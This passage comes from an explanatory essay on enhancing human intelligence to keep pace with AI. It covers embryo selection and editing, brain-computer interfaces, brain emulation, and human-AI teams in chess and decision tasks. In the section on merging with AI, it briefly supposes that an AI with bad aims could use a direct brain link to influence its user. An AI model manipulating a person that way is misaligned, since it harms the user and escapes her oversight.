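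Both companies' headline figures apply to people of European ancestry. In the American sample, Herasight's score kept only 66 per cent of its effect among African Americans and 59 per cent among East Asian Americans, though the East Asian American group was small. For those families, a gain of 7 points would shrink to between 4 and 5.

According to InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026), the computational biologist Lior Pachter objected that the 10.8-point figure assumes people don't choose partners who resemble them, which is false for cognitive traits. When high scorers have children with high scorers, families differ more from one another, and less than half of the population's variation remains within each family. The error is probably modest. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.2 between partners' scores, the gain from the best of ten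 would fall from 7.1 points to 6.4.

Losses during IVF could reduce the gain more. If each embryo has a 40 per cent chance of becoming a child, about four of ten could become children, and choosing the best of four gains less than 5 points. Parents may also care about things other than IQ. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly discusses why most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. Parents who shortlist the top three of ten and choose among those by health would gain about 5 points. Komando mentions an unnamed outside analysis that also estimated a gain of about 5 points.

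### What the professional bodies object to

On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. It found that Nucleus's evidence didn't show that the company could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal, as The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reported.

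The regulator's finding is compatible with an average gain of 7 points, because IQs within a family vary widely for reasons that the score doesn't capture. If siblings' IQs have a correlation of 0.5, roughly the usual finding, a child chosen as the best of ten embryos would still have a lower IQ than an unselected brother or sister about three times in ten. The advertisements promised more than this improvement in the odds.

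Medical societies object to the service itself. In an ethics opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) tells doctors not to use the technique for nonmedical traits, which it places outside the scope of reproductive medicine. Even for disease, ASRM wants it used only in research supervised by an ethics board. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) holds that the technique "should not be offered at this time" (quoted in Center for Genetics and Society's *ACMG*). In a statement on embryo testing for common diseases, ACMG noted that only a few published studies supported it.

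Some critics dislike the industry's language as much as its science. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* describes "genetic optimization" as tone-deaf marketing. The phrase is misleading because selecting an embryo doesn't change its DNA, so parents can't get a variant that neither of them has.

These bodies are asking for evidence of benefit and safety before clinics sell the test, which is the normal standard in medicine. None has shown that the expected gain is zero. Selection could produce better researchers through an average gain across many children, even if the score is often wrong about a particular child.

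### What a few points do to the far tail

A 7-point rise in IQ hardly changes an average child's prospects, but the same rise across a group has a larger proportional effect at the extremes. If a group's mean IQ rises from 100 to 107 and the spread stays the same, the share above 145 rises about fourfold.

| IQ above | Share at a mean of 100 | Share at a mean of 107 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
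| 130 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 16 | 2.8 times |
| 145 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 177 | 4.2 times |
| 160 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 4,900 | 6.5 times |

Steve Hsu, a physicist and co-founder of the testing company Genomic Prediction, has said that people would be interested in a test that gave their child "a three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT" (quoted in Martschenko and Trejo, 2026). A 7-point shift in IQ would roughly triple the chance of admission if the only requirement were an IQ of 130.

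The fourfold figure is somewhat too high because children selected for high scores differ less in score than unselected children do. Allowing for this reduces the standard deviation from 15 to about 14.5, and the share above 145 then rises only 3.3-fold.

A larger problem is that the method reaches few children. According to Komando, about 2 in 100 American babies are conceived through IVF. If all those families had ten viable embryos each and chose by IQ alone, the number of American children with IQs above 145 would rise by 5 or 6 per cent.

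Selection on this scale wouldn't create anyone unlike the people who already exist, so Yudkowsky's objection to modest methods fully applies. One round also can't get close to the target in the overview of strong amplification methods, which is seven standard deviations, or 105 points. With Nucleus's accuracy, even choosing the best of a million embryos would add only about 22 points.

### Repeating the selection in the laboratory

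Animal breeders produce large changes by selecting in every generation. Commercial chickens are about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, a figure that supporters of human enhancement often cite. Achieving similar changes in humans through ordinary reproduction would take centuries, and few people would agree to take part.

Shulman and Bostrom described iterated embryo selection, a way to shorten the time between generations. A laboratory makes a batch of embryos and chooses those with the highest scores. It takes stem cells from the chosen embryos and turns them into eggs and sperm, which it combines to make the next batch. Nobody has to be born or grow up between rounds, so a generation might take six months or less. After the last round, a clinic transfers an embryo to a womb in the usual way.

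Shulman and Bostrom estimate that, with a near-perfect polygenic score, ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by somewhat less than 130 points. If the score were as accurate as Nucleus's and each round added 7 points, a gain of 105 points would take fifteen rounds, or under eight years.

The gain from each round would shrink, however, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation that the next one depends on. Embryos from one couple are also siblings, so crossing them repeatedly would cause the usual harms of inbreeding. A laboratory would have to begin with several unrelated couples, each contributing only part of the final child's genes. The score would also become less reliable, because geneticists build it from data on ordinary people, and after ten rounds the embryos would have combinations of variants that no living person has.

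The missing step is turning human stem cells into working eggs and sperm. In 2016, Japanese researchers grew mouse eggs from skin cells entirely in the laboratory, and a few per cent of the resulting embryos became healthy pups. Human eggs take far longer to mature, and the developing cells must reset the chemical marks that control when genes are active. If this reset goes wrong, the child may be seriously ill.

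In a human experiment from September 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University tried a shortcut. They put the nucleus of a skin cell into a donor egg whose own nucleus had been removed, then prompted the egg to discard half of the chromosomes, as a normal egg does. The team made and fertilised 82 such eggs. About 9 per cent developed for six days, and all had chromosomal abnormalities, because the eggs had discarded chromosomes more or less at random. The researchers thought clinical trials were at least a decade away. Even if perfected, the method would need a donor egg for every egg it produced, making it a poor basis for ten rounds of selection.

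Establishing safety would take even longer. Each round in the laboratory gives cells another chance to acquire mutations, and some kinds of damage might appear only in childhood or later. The laboratory work could be finished within a few years, but the first trustworthy evidence about the method would come from following children as they grow up.

### Editing embryos

Editing could in principle achieve in one generation what iterated selection does in many. A scientist would find the places where an embryo has the less favourable form of a variant and replace that form with the better one, so the parents' genes would no longer limit the possible gain.

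That potential looks enormous in a simple calculation. Suppose 20,000 variants affect intelligence, all have equal effects, and both forms of each are equally common. Someone with every favourable form would be 200 genetic standard deviations above the mean. If each deviation is worth 8 IQ points, the predicted IQ is 1,700, a figure at least one supporter has put forward. The same supporter conceded that such a person might not be possible in any meaningful sense, because the size of the birth canal and the brain's demand for energy would limit intelligence long before that point. The calculation shows only that other limits would be reached before the supply of variants ran out. It assumes that effects keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone has measured them.

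Even much smaller gains are difficult, first because it is hard to know which variants to edit. A polygenic score can use a variant that has no effect itself but lies near one that does, because embryos inherit DNA in long stretches and the two are usually inherited together. Editing the variant that has no effect adds nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that each correct edit adds a quarter of a point, so 120 correct edits would add 30 points. If only one target in four is the variant that has the effect, the same number of edits would add 7.5 points, about as much as choosing the best of ten embryos, and 90 of them would bring risk without benefit.

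Making that many edits is hard too. The original CRISPR method cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break. When researchers in New York tried this in human embryos in 2020, about half the breaks went unrepaired, and some cells lost much or all of a chromosome. Newer base editors change a single letter without cutting both strands, which avoids the worst of this damage. But errors still accumulate with the number of edits. If 100 edits each work 90 per cent of the time, only about one cell in 38,000 gets all of them. If each edit also has a 1 per cent chance of causing a harmful change elsewhere, 63 per cent of cells have at least one such change.

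A laboratory can cope with such odds if it edits stem cells instead of an embryo. It can grow millions of them, read the DNA of the survivors and keep a line that was edited correctly. Supporters of editing regard the next step, turning one of those cells into an embryo, as the main obstacle. Cloning works in pigs. In March 2024 surgeons in Boston gave a living patient a kidney from a pig cloned from cells with 69 edits. Primates are much harder to clone. The Chinese team that produced the first two monkeys by this method, in 2018, had to transfer 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers. One supporter who works on gene editing complained that a team with a promising alternative to cloning couldn't raise $4 million for tests in primates. The lack of such a small sum suggests that governments or rich donors could speed up this research considerably.

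Editing an embryo directly avoids cloning but gives no opportunity to select correctly edited cells. If the editing happens after the embryo has begun dividing, some cells get the change and others don't. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first edited babies, twins born from embryos in which he had altered one gene to try to make the children resistant to HIV. His data suggested that at least one twin had a mixture of edited and unedited cells. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

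Many countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress has for years barred the drug regulator from considering applications for such trials. These restrictions exist partly because edited people would pass the changes to their descendants, and D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that the effects on the species remain unclear. Embryo selection raises this worry less because the couple could have had the same child without it.

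Side effects are also a concern. Among American children, a higher Herasight score went with fewer symptoms of attention disorder and psychosis, and the researchers found no link with more autistic traits. This is reassuring about modest gains, but the children were all within the ordinary range, so the result provides little evidence about a person with a hundred genetic changes in the same direction. Supporters answer that chickens grew unhealthy because breeders selected for weight and little else, and that people could select for health as well as intelligence.

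### Editing the brains of adults

Adult editing is the only genetic method that wouldn't require waiting for a child to grow up. Doctors would deliver gene editors into an adult's brain, perhaps that of a researcher working on alignment, and change the variants in the neurons. Its supporters took it up partly because they expected AI to arrive before any selected or edited child could help. If the treatment stayed in the brain, it wouldn't change eggs or sperm, so the patient's children wouldn't inherit the edits, and the law treats this kind of editing more like other medicine.

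Doctors have already designed a gene editor for a single patient. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia reported that it had treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, who had a rare and often fatal defect in one gene. The team built a base editor for his mutation in about six months and delivered it to his liver in tiny particles of fat, and he improved enough to go home.

The liver is an easy target because it absorbs such particles from the blood. The brain has a barrier that keeps most of them out. Some viruses can carry genes across it, but they have little room for cargo, and after one dose the immune system may attack the next. A treatment for intelligence would have to deliver dozens or hundreds of edits to a large fraction of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. The liver could tolerate an editing error that killed one cell in a thousand because it regrows, but in the brain the same error would kill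 some 86 million neurons, and adults replace very few.

Even if delivery worked perfectly, the treatment might do nothing, because many of the variants that affect intelligence probably act while the brain is forming, by influencing how many neurons grow and where they connect. Editing those variants at thirty would be too late to change that process. Other variants may affect how synapses work throughout life, and editing those could help an adult. Nobody knows how much of the total effect comes from each group, and polygenic scores can't be used to find out, since each person in the data has had the same variants since conception. Finding out would require editing genes in the brains of healthy volunteers, or of animals, whose intelligence may depend on different genes.

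## Brain implants and brain emulation

Brain implants and whole-brain emulation would both enhance people who are already adults, so there would be no need to wait for a generation of children to grow up. Both are held back by how little anyone knows about the way brains represent information. To build an implant, engineers need only a small part of this knowledge, namely which patterns of activity go with which word or movement, and a few people with paralysis already use implants at home for hours every day. Emulation would require far more, because engineers would have to know which details of every neuron matter and which they can ignore. By the end of 2025, the most complex brain that anyone had fully mapped was a fruit fly's.

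### How a device reads a brain

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, and an implanted electrode picks up the pulses of the few neurons nearest to it. A device can count the pulses at several hundred electrodes fifty times a second, and a program called a decoder turns the counts into letters, words or cursor movements.

Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a trial in which two people with paralysis typed by attempting to move their fingers. Electrodes recorded from the precentral gyrus, the strip of the brain that controls movement, and an AI model predicted which key each attempted movement would have hit. A language model then corrected the text. If the recording fits "cat" and "cay" equally well, for instance, it picks "cat". Decoders learn from examples, and according to Brown University's *Brain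 computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026), as few as 30 practice sentences were enough to calibrate this system.

Speech implants work in much the same way, except that the person tries to speak and the decoder identifies the sounds. Both kinds of implant mainly read attempts to move. Jiang notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) that some recent decoders can also reconstruct language that people only imagine.

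The recordings drift from day to day, so a decoder that worked on Monday may make mistakes by Thursday. Neuralink, the implant company Elon Musk founded in 2016, addressed this by training a model on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' brain activity. *Рекорд мозга* (Antipov, 2026) reports that some decoders then lasted weeks instead of days, and that some users needed ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day.

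Sensors outside the head avoid surgery but get a weaker signal. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, which the skull blurs. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields, which pass through the skull almost undistorted, but most MEG scanners are large machines in shielded rooms. In a test with 35 volunteers, *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) found that a decoder got 32 per cent of typed characters wrong with MEG and 67 per cent with EEG.

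Ultrasound devices detect changes in blood flow, which rises where neurons are active. Blood takes a second or more to respond, so ultrasound can show which regions are active but can't follow the individual neural pulses behind a word. Constantin (2026) reports in *Bridge Neurotech raises $13.5M to read brains with ultrasound, no implant* that two start-ups are nevertheless building ultrasound interfaces. Bridge Neurotech was recruiting volunteers for its first human study in October 2026, and Merge Labs is backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

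### The best results so far

On 28 October 2026 Neuralink announced early results for a speech implant. Its user had ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, and in the first week of use produced 75 words a minute from a vocabulary of 125,000, with 5.8 per cent of the words wrong. The trial will include about six people and mainly measures safety, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). 江流川 (2026) points out in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that Neuralink hasn't said whether 75 was the average or peak speed, or whether it set the sentences in advance.

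Other teams reached similar speeds earlier. In 2023 a group in San Francisco reported 78 words a minute and one at Stanford reported 62. The Stanford system got 23.8 per cent of words wrong with a vocabulary the same size as Neuralink's. If the tests are comparable, the error rate has fallen by three quarters in three years, while speed has hardly changed.

The best evidence that an implant can be reliable comes from the University of California, Davis. One man with ALS used a speech implant at home for 19 months, for more than 3,800 hours (between six and seven hours a day) and 180,000 sentences. He worked full time and could use the implant without researchers present, and the system was 99 per cent accurate, according to *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026). In September 2026 Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, announced that its first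 participant had used an implant to talk with her grandchildren by telephone in words she chose herself.

Typing implants are slower but can be very accurate. The faster of the two people in the typing trial reached 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), Neuralink's participants have typed at up to 40 words a minute, and 21 people had the company's implants in January.

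Meta has the best results without surgery. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) presents Brain2Qwerty v2, Meta's second model for decoding typing. Nine healthy volunteers each spent ten hours in an MEG scanner, where they heard sentences and then typed them, 22,000 in all. The model got 39 per cent of the words wrong on average. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports that the figure for the best participant was 22 per cent.

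Much of that accuracy comes from a language model. Without it, 55 per cent of the words are wrong. But the model produces fluent sentences even when the signal is too weak to support them. When one volunteer typed "cars are not allowed on this road", the output was "had she not fallen down the stairs". A reader would recognise gibberish as a decoding failure, but could mistake a fluent sentence for what the person meant.

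The first Brain2Qwerty needed the exact time of each keystroke, which also raised the suspicion that such models relied on typing rhythm rather than brain activity. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested this by replacing the recordings with artificial signals that preserved the timing. Accuracy fell from 34.9 to 6.8 per cent, close to the 3.45 per cent expected by chance, so the model had been using brain activity. Version 2 does not need the keystroke times.

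Accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling brings the same improvement but requires more new data than the last. Another difficulty is that the model learns from people typing, which its intended users can't do (The Next Web, *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required*, 2026).

### Restoring an ability and exceeding one

These devices restore abilities that most people already have. The current trials listed in Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* are for people with paralysis or severe speech impairment, and a trial for people with severe vision loss is planned. Communicating at 75 words a minute is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise pick out letters with her eyes. But a healthy person can already speak about twice as fast, so brain surgery would not help her communicate faster.

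Pointing at targets on a screen is the only skill at which an implant user may have surpassed healthy people. A Neuralink participant selected targets at 11.32 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy, while healthy people typically reach 8 to 10 with a mouse. The comparison is rough because laboratories use different tasks and count bits differently. Even if the figures are comparable, selecting targets 13 to 42 per cent faster would hardly change how much a researcher discovers.

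The risks also look different to a healthy person. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* mentions that only 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes were working in Neuralink's first patient. A patient may think a partly working implant is well worth an operation, but a healthy person may not. Bridge's founder estimated that only about a hundred people had received an implanted interface by October 2026, so little is known about what happens over decades.

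An implant might do more for intelligence by improving thought itself. In 2018 an American team worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region that helps form memories. The team recorded the patterns of activity that preceded correct answers in a memory test, then stimulated the hippocampus with similar patterns, and scores rose by about a third. The experiment involved few patients, many of whom had poor memories, so it doesn't show that stimulation would help someone whose memory is already good.

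### The bandwidth argument

Musk wants Neuralink to do more than treat patients. Like Licklider, he talks of symbiosis between people and computers, and he believes the obstacle is bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between them. In 2018 he said that communicating through your fingers is "just too slow."

Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that slow fingers don't explain why human output is slow. They measure behaviour in bits per second, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each new character adds only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. By the same conversion, 12 words a minute is equivalent to one bit per second.

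| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted typing, BrainGate implant (2026 trial) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Attempted typing, Neuralink implant | 40 | 3.3 |
| Attempted speech, Neuralink implant | 75 | 6.3 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Speaking at the pace of a lecture | 160 | 13 |
| Reading | 340–540 | 28–45 |

People seem to take in information about as slowly in tasks that need little movement as they do when typing, which suggests that slow fingers are not the main limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solve it without looking. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or about 65 bits of information, so he took in about 12 bits per second, close to the typist's rate. Of the twelve activities that Zheng and Meister list, from memorising playing cards to playing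 StarCraft, nine fall between 5 and 18 bits per second. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that a telephone would be enough for that.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute the figure. Zheng and Meister's own list includes an estimate of 39 bits per second for speech, three times what their typing method gives. That estimate is higher because it makes less allowance for how well earlier words predict later ones. Jiang points out that the measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so the results can't rule out faster internal thought.

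Still, nothing on the list exceeds 50 bits per second. An implant that let someone express herself as fast as she can read would bring her to three to four and a half times the typist's rate. A language model that writes 75 words a second would still be about ten times faster than her, and its operator could run thousands of copies. The implant could make her better at her work, but she couldn't match the model's speed.

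Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make a related objection about getting information into the brain. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they observe that screens already deliver information in a form the visual system absorbs very well. To beat reading, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into the person's existing beliefs and skills, and psychologists and neuroscientists are still far from knowing the brain's "data format" for these. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this is impossible, but they compare trying to match AI this way to building cyborg horses in 1908 to compete with the Model T.

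The objection is strong because people usually spend more time understanding information than receiving it. A mathematician may read a proof in five minutes and need an afternoon to understand it. An implant that delivered the text in one second would save her only the five minutes. Physical skills look even harder to transfer. Jiang argues that a pattern of activity copied from one pianist's brain would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles and past practice, and that people acquire such skills by making errors, feeling them and correcting them.

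Matt Angle of Paradromics replied to Zheng and Meister on behalf of people who build implants in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He concedes much of their case and doubts that input and output are what limit people, but he defends fast devices for other reasons. One is that a device needs a detailed recording even to extract a small message, just as a speed camera needs a sharp photograph to read a few characters on a number plate. This helps explain how Paradromics can advertise more than 200 bits per second for its hardware, since that figure measures what the device collects, not what a person chooses to express.

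Angle's other reason is that people want experience as well as results. In a game where the player throws a ball into the left hoop for a cat and the right hoop for a dog, each decision carries one bit of information. A paralysed player could send that bit to a robot, but would miss the experience of playing. This is a good argument for giving patients richer sensation and control, but not evidence that the same device would make a healthy person more intelligent.

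Conduit trains AI to turn brain activity into text using sensors outside the head. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, predicts that with this technology people will talk to their AIs mainly by thought within a couple of years. She imagines wearing a headband while she looks over an AI agent's work. The labels on a graph confuse her, and ten seconds later the agent has received a request to relabel it. The decoder doesn't need to be very accurate, because the AI fills in the gaps from context, much as a navigation app corrects a poor satellite signal by assuming that the car is on a road.

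This partly avoids Zheng and Meister's limit, which applies to what people deliberately choose. If a device can detect confusion or surprise that its user wouldn't type, the AI learns more about what she wants without her choosing any faster. But these reactions aren't decisions, and Jiang argues that decoded activity becomes a person's own expression only when she has selected or confirmed it, which takes time. In Bashkansky's scenario the requests go out automatically, so the speed comes from letting the AI act on its guesses. The more guesses the user leaves unchecked, the fewer decisions she makes herself, and augmentation differs from standalone AI because the person makes the decisions.

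Some proponents of merging with AI also hope it would make AI safer. Altman wrote in 2017 that a merge was probably the best case, because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. Musk said the same year that with a tight enough symbiosis the AI "wouldn't be 'other'". He said it would relate to a person's cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, which is involved in emotion and drives. This comparison assumes, without showing, that the AI would serve the person. The cortex serves the older drives because the two evolved together in one body that lived or died as a whole, and a fast connection to a separately trained AI wouldn't reproduce that history. If the AI's aims are bad, a direct link to its user's brain might give it a new way to influence her.

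### Scanning, mapping and simulating a brain

Emulation would remove the bandwidth limit by moving the whole mind onto the computer. If a simulated brain ran 100 times faster than a biological one, its thinking and speech would both speed up to roughly 1,000 bits per second.

The first step is to scan the brain. Technicians preserve it, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. This process destroys the brain. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another, to produce a wiring diagram called a connectome. Finally, a program simulates the neurons, calculating how incoming pulses affect each one and when it sends a pulse of its own.

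In October 2024 an international consortium called FlyWire published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. AI did most of the tracing, but people spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting it. At the same rate per neuron, correcting a map of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 20 million person-years, so mapping a human brain is infeasible until the software makes far fewer mistakes.

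Researchers have only begun to map mammalian brains. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched films, so they could compare the wiring with what the cells did. The data occupy about 1.6 million gigabytes. A human brain is more than a million times larger than the mapped tissue, and a map of it at the same resolution would need around 2 trillion gigabytes.

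Even a perfect connectome doesn't directly show how strongly each synapse acts, how hormones and other chemicals alter whole circuits, or how the connections change as the animal learns. Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has just 302 neurons, in 1986, and modellers are still trying to reproduce the worm's full range of behaviour.

Crude models work surprisingly well for some purposes. In 2024 researchers simulated the entire fly brain, with every neuron simply adding up its incoming pulses and firing when the total crossed a threshold. When they switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts fired too, as they do in a living fly. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body that could walk, groom itself and feed. Its engineers chose which brain signals would trigger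 which movements, and other software handled the details of moving the legs, so the brain model's wiring produced only part of the behaviour.

In November 2025, American and Japanese researchers used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulation ran around thirty times slower than real time. The researchers built the model from data on many mice, so it represents a typical cortex and doesn't have any particular mouse's memories. An emulation has to behave like one particular original, so an emulation of a person would have to remember the same things and care about the same people as she did.

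### A person who can be copied

A successful emulation could be classed as augmentation or standalone AI, depending on whether it counts as a person. Personhood matters for law and ethics, but less for predicting the danger, because an emulation would have some properties of both routes.

An emulation's motives would come from the person it copies. If the first emulation were of a careful alignment researcher, it would start with her concern for other people and her fear of a catastrophe, and her colleagues could judge it by what they knew of her life. Developers of an AI trained from scratch have no comparable evidence.

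Her abilities would spread like software. Zheng and Meister estimate that specifying the strength of all 10¹⁴ synapses in a human brain would take at most about 50 terabytes, far less than the raw scan. Someone could copy that much data in about 11 hours over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. A thousand copies running 100 times faster than a biological brain would do as much work in a year as 100,000 researchers. They would also share all her blind spots, so a mistaken argument that convinced one copy might convince them all.

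How safe an emulation is depends on how accurately it copies the brain. Some people with frontal lobe damage still do well on intelligence tests, even though their judgement and their concern for others have changed greatly. A small, systematic error in an emulation might have the same effect, and a test of ability wouldn't reveal it. Brain injuries are therefore evidence against the optimistic argument that brains are so intricate that a bad copy won't work at all, so any emulation that works will have roughly the right motives.

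An emulation's motives could also change after it was copied perfectly. Its operators could alter a thousand copies in different ways, keep the one that worked best and repeat the process. This is much like embryo selection, but without the wait between generations. If they judged the copies by output alone, they might end up with minds that never tire or object and have lost much of what made the original trustworthy. Even an unaltered emulation would have human weaknesses, and few people have had their honesty tested by anything like having a thousand tireless copies of themselves. Starting with many different people would help, since the others could restrain one who turned out badly.

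The advantage of human motives is greatest at the beginning, when emulations are slow, unmodified and few. Speeding them up, modifying them and copying them would make them transformative, but would also give their motives more opportunities to change.

### When brain research helps AI first

Brain research can also contribute to AI. Neurons of the same type repeat across the retina, each processing its own patch of the image in the same way. Zheng and Meister note that designers of image-recognition systems adopted this arrangement in convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small set of calculations to every part of a picture.

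Yudkowsky and Soares worry that scientists who only half understood the brain's data formats might inspire AI researchers before biologists could finish their work. Suppose neuroscientists discovered how the cortex stores a new fact after a single exposure without disturbing older ones. To use the discovery in an implant, engineers would have to build a device that could write to the right synapses, test it in animals and then run years of human trials. An AI company could try a rough version in software the same week, and the idea could work there even if it were wrong about the brain.

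Some kinds of research are more likely to speed up AI than others. A decoder that recognises attempted finger movements reveals little about how people reason. Knowing how to write memories into a brain, or improve thinking directly, would be much more useful to an AI developer, so the implants most likely to raise intelligence also carry the greatest risk. With emulation, the risk is neuromorphic AI, which Bostrom expected to arrive before full emulation and which would have some of the brain's abilities without any person's motives.

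At present, AI helps brain research more than brain research helps AI. AI traces neurons through microscope images, and Meta's decoder uses a language model and code that AI agents helped improve. Detailed maps of the brain have contributed little to today's leading AI systems, which have advanced much faster than neuroscience. While that continues, an occasional idea from brain research may not change which route reaches transformative capability first. Such an idea would matter more under the halt to AI development that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, because brain research would then be one of the few remaining sources of new ideas for building AI.

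## People working with AI tools

AI tools are the only form of augmentation already in mass use, and an improved model can reach every user on the day of its release. But users stay much the same as the tool improves, so their share of the joint work shrinks unless they find something new to contribute. This has already happened in chess, where computers once benefited from human help and now gain almost nothing from it.

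### How long people helped chess computers

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. Kasparov (2010) later described the aim as "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". From 2005 to 2008, eight online "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs with three computers won the first, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were much weaker players, but they were good at getting their programs to analyze the right positions deeply.

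*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* examines whether such teams played better than programs. It uses a newer program, Stockfish 4, to evaluate 850 performances by freestyle teams and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's moves, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers'. So human help probably improved play in 2008, but not by much.

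People helped most with plans too long for chess programs to calculate. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use any program. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a game in which the programs of the time recommended that White castle and stay a pawn ahead. Edwards, playing White, saw that the extra pawn was useless because Black could block the dark squares and hold a draw. He moved a rook instead, reached a different endgame and won.

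Such wins became rare once engines used neural networks. An engine playing alone won a large freestyle tournament in 2017, and the best human-computer team came third. Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship, which ended in 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. *Lengthy Correspondence* (The Spectator, 2022) attributes one win to an opponent's apparent clerical error and the other to a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Leaving those two aside, the other 120 games of the final produced one ordinary win. A contributor to *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, points out that the next final had 126 draws and no wins.

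Human judgement therefore stopped helping to win chess games at the highest level sometime between 2017 and 2022, 20 to 25 years after Deep Blue's victory. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reported that a program had also taken over the one job that had seemed to remain for people, deciding which engine to trust when two disagreed.

The draws don't quite prove that people contribute nothing. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, then a team that plays perfectly can't show that it is better than an engine that does the same. In one game of his final, Edwards had a plan that he thought would break down his opponent's position, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules make that a draw. Scientific research has no such limit, so people might go on contributing for longer there than in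 chess. Chess also has a fixed goal, whereas much of the work in designing a product or a policy is finding out what people want from it.

### When a person makes the answer worse

The broadest evidence outside chess comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the human-AI team did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Martech Zone, a marketing site, gives the gap as 0.23 standard deviations, which would put the average team at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results.

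This standard is demanding because a person working with an AI can easily outperform an unaided person and still do worse than the AI alone. According to MIT Sloan, human-AI combinations were most likely to succeed on tasks where people outperformed the AI and on tasks that involved creating content.

The reason is easiest to see with yes-or-no questions. Suppose the AI gives an answer and a person decides whether to overrule it. If the AI is right with probability *a*, and she corrects a share *p* of its errors but overturns a share *q* of its right answers, then:

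team accuracy = *a* + *p*(1 − *a*) − *qa*

She improves the result only if *p*(1 − *a*) is larger than *qa*. Suppose she catches half of the AI's errors, which is a high estimate if the AI is better at the task than she is.

| AI's accuracy alone | Share of right answers she can overturn before the team does worse than the AI |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% |

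When an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, a person checking its answers can wrongly overrule it fairly often and the team will still do as well as the AI alone. When the AI is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a person who catches half of its mistakes can overrule only about one in 2,000 of its right answers before the team does worse. All the experiments in the meta-analysis are more than three years old, and AI has improved greatly since then. On questions of this type, teams probably now compare less well with the AI alone, unless people have learned to overrule it less often.

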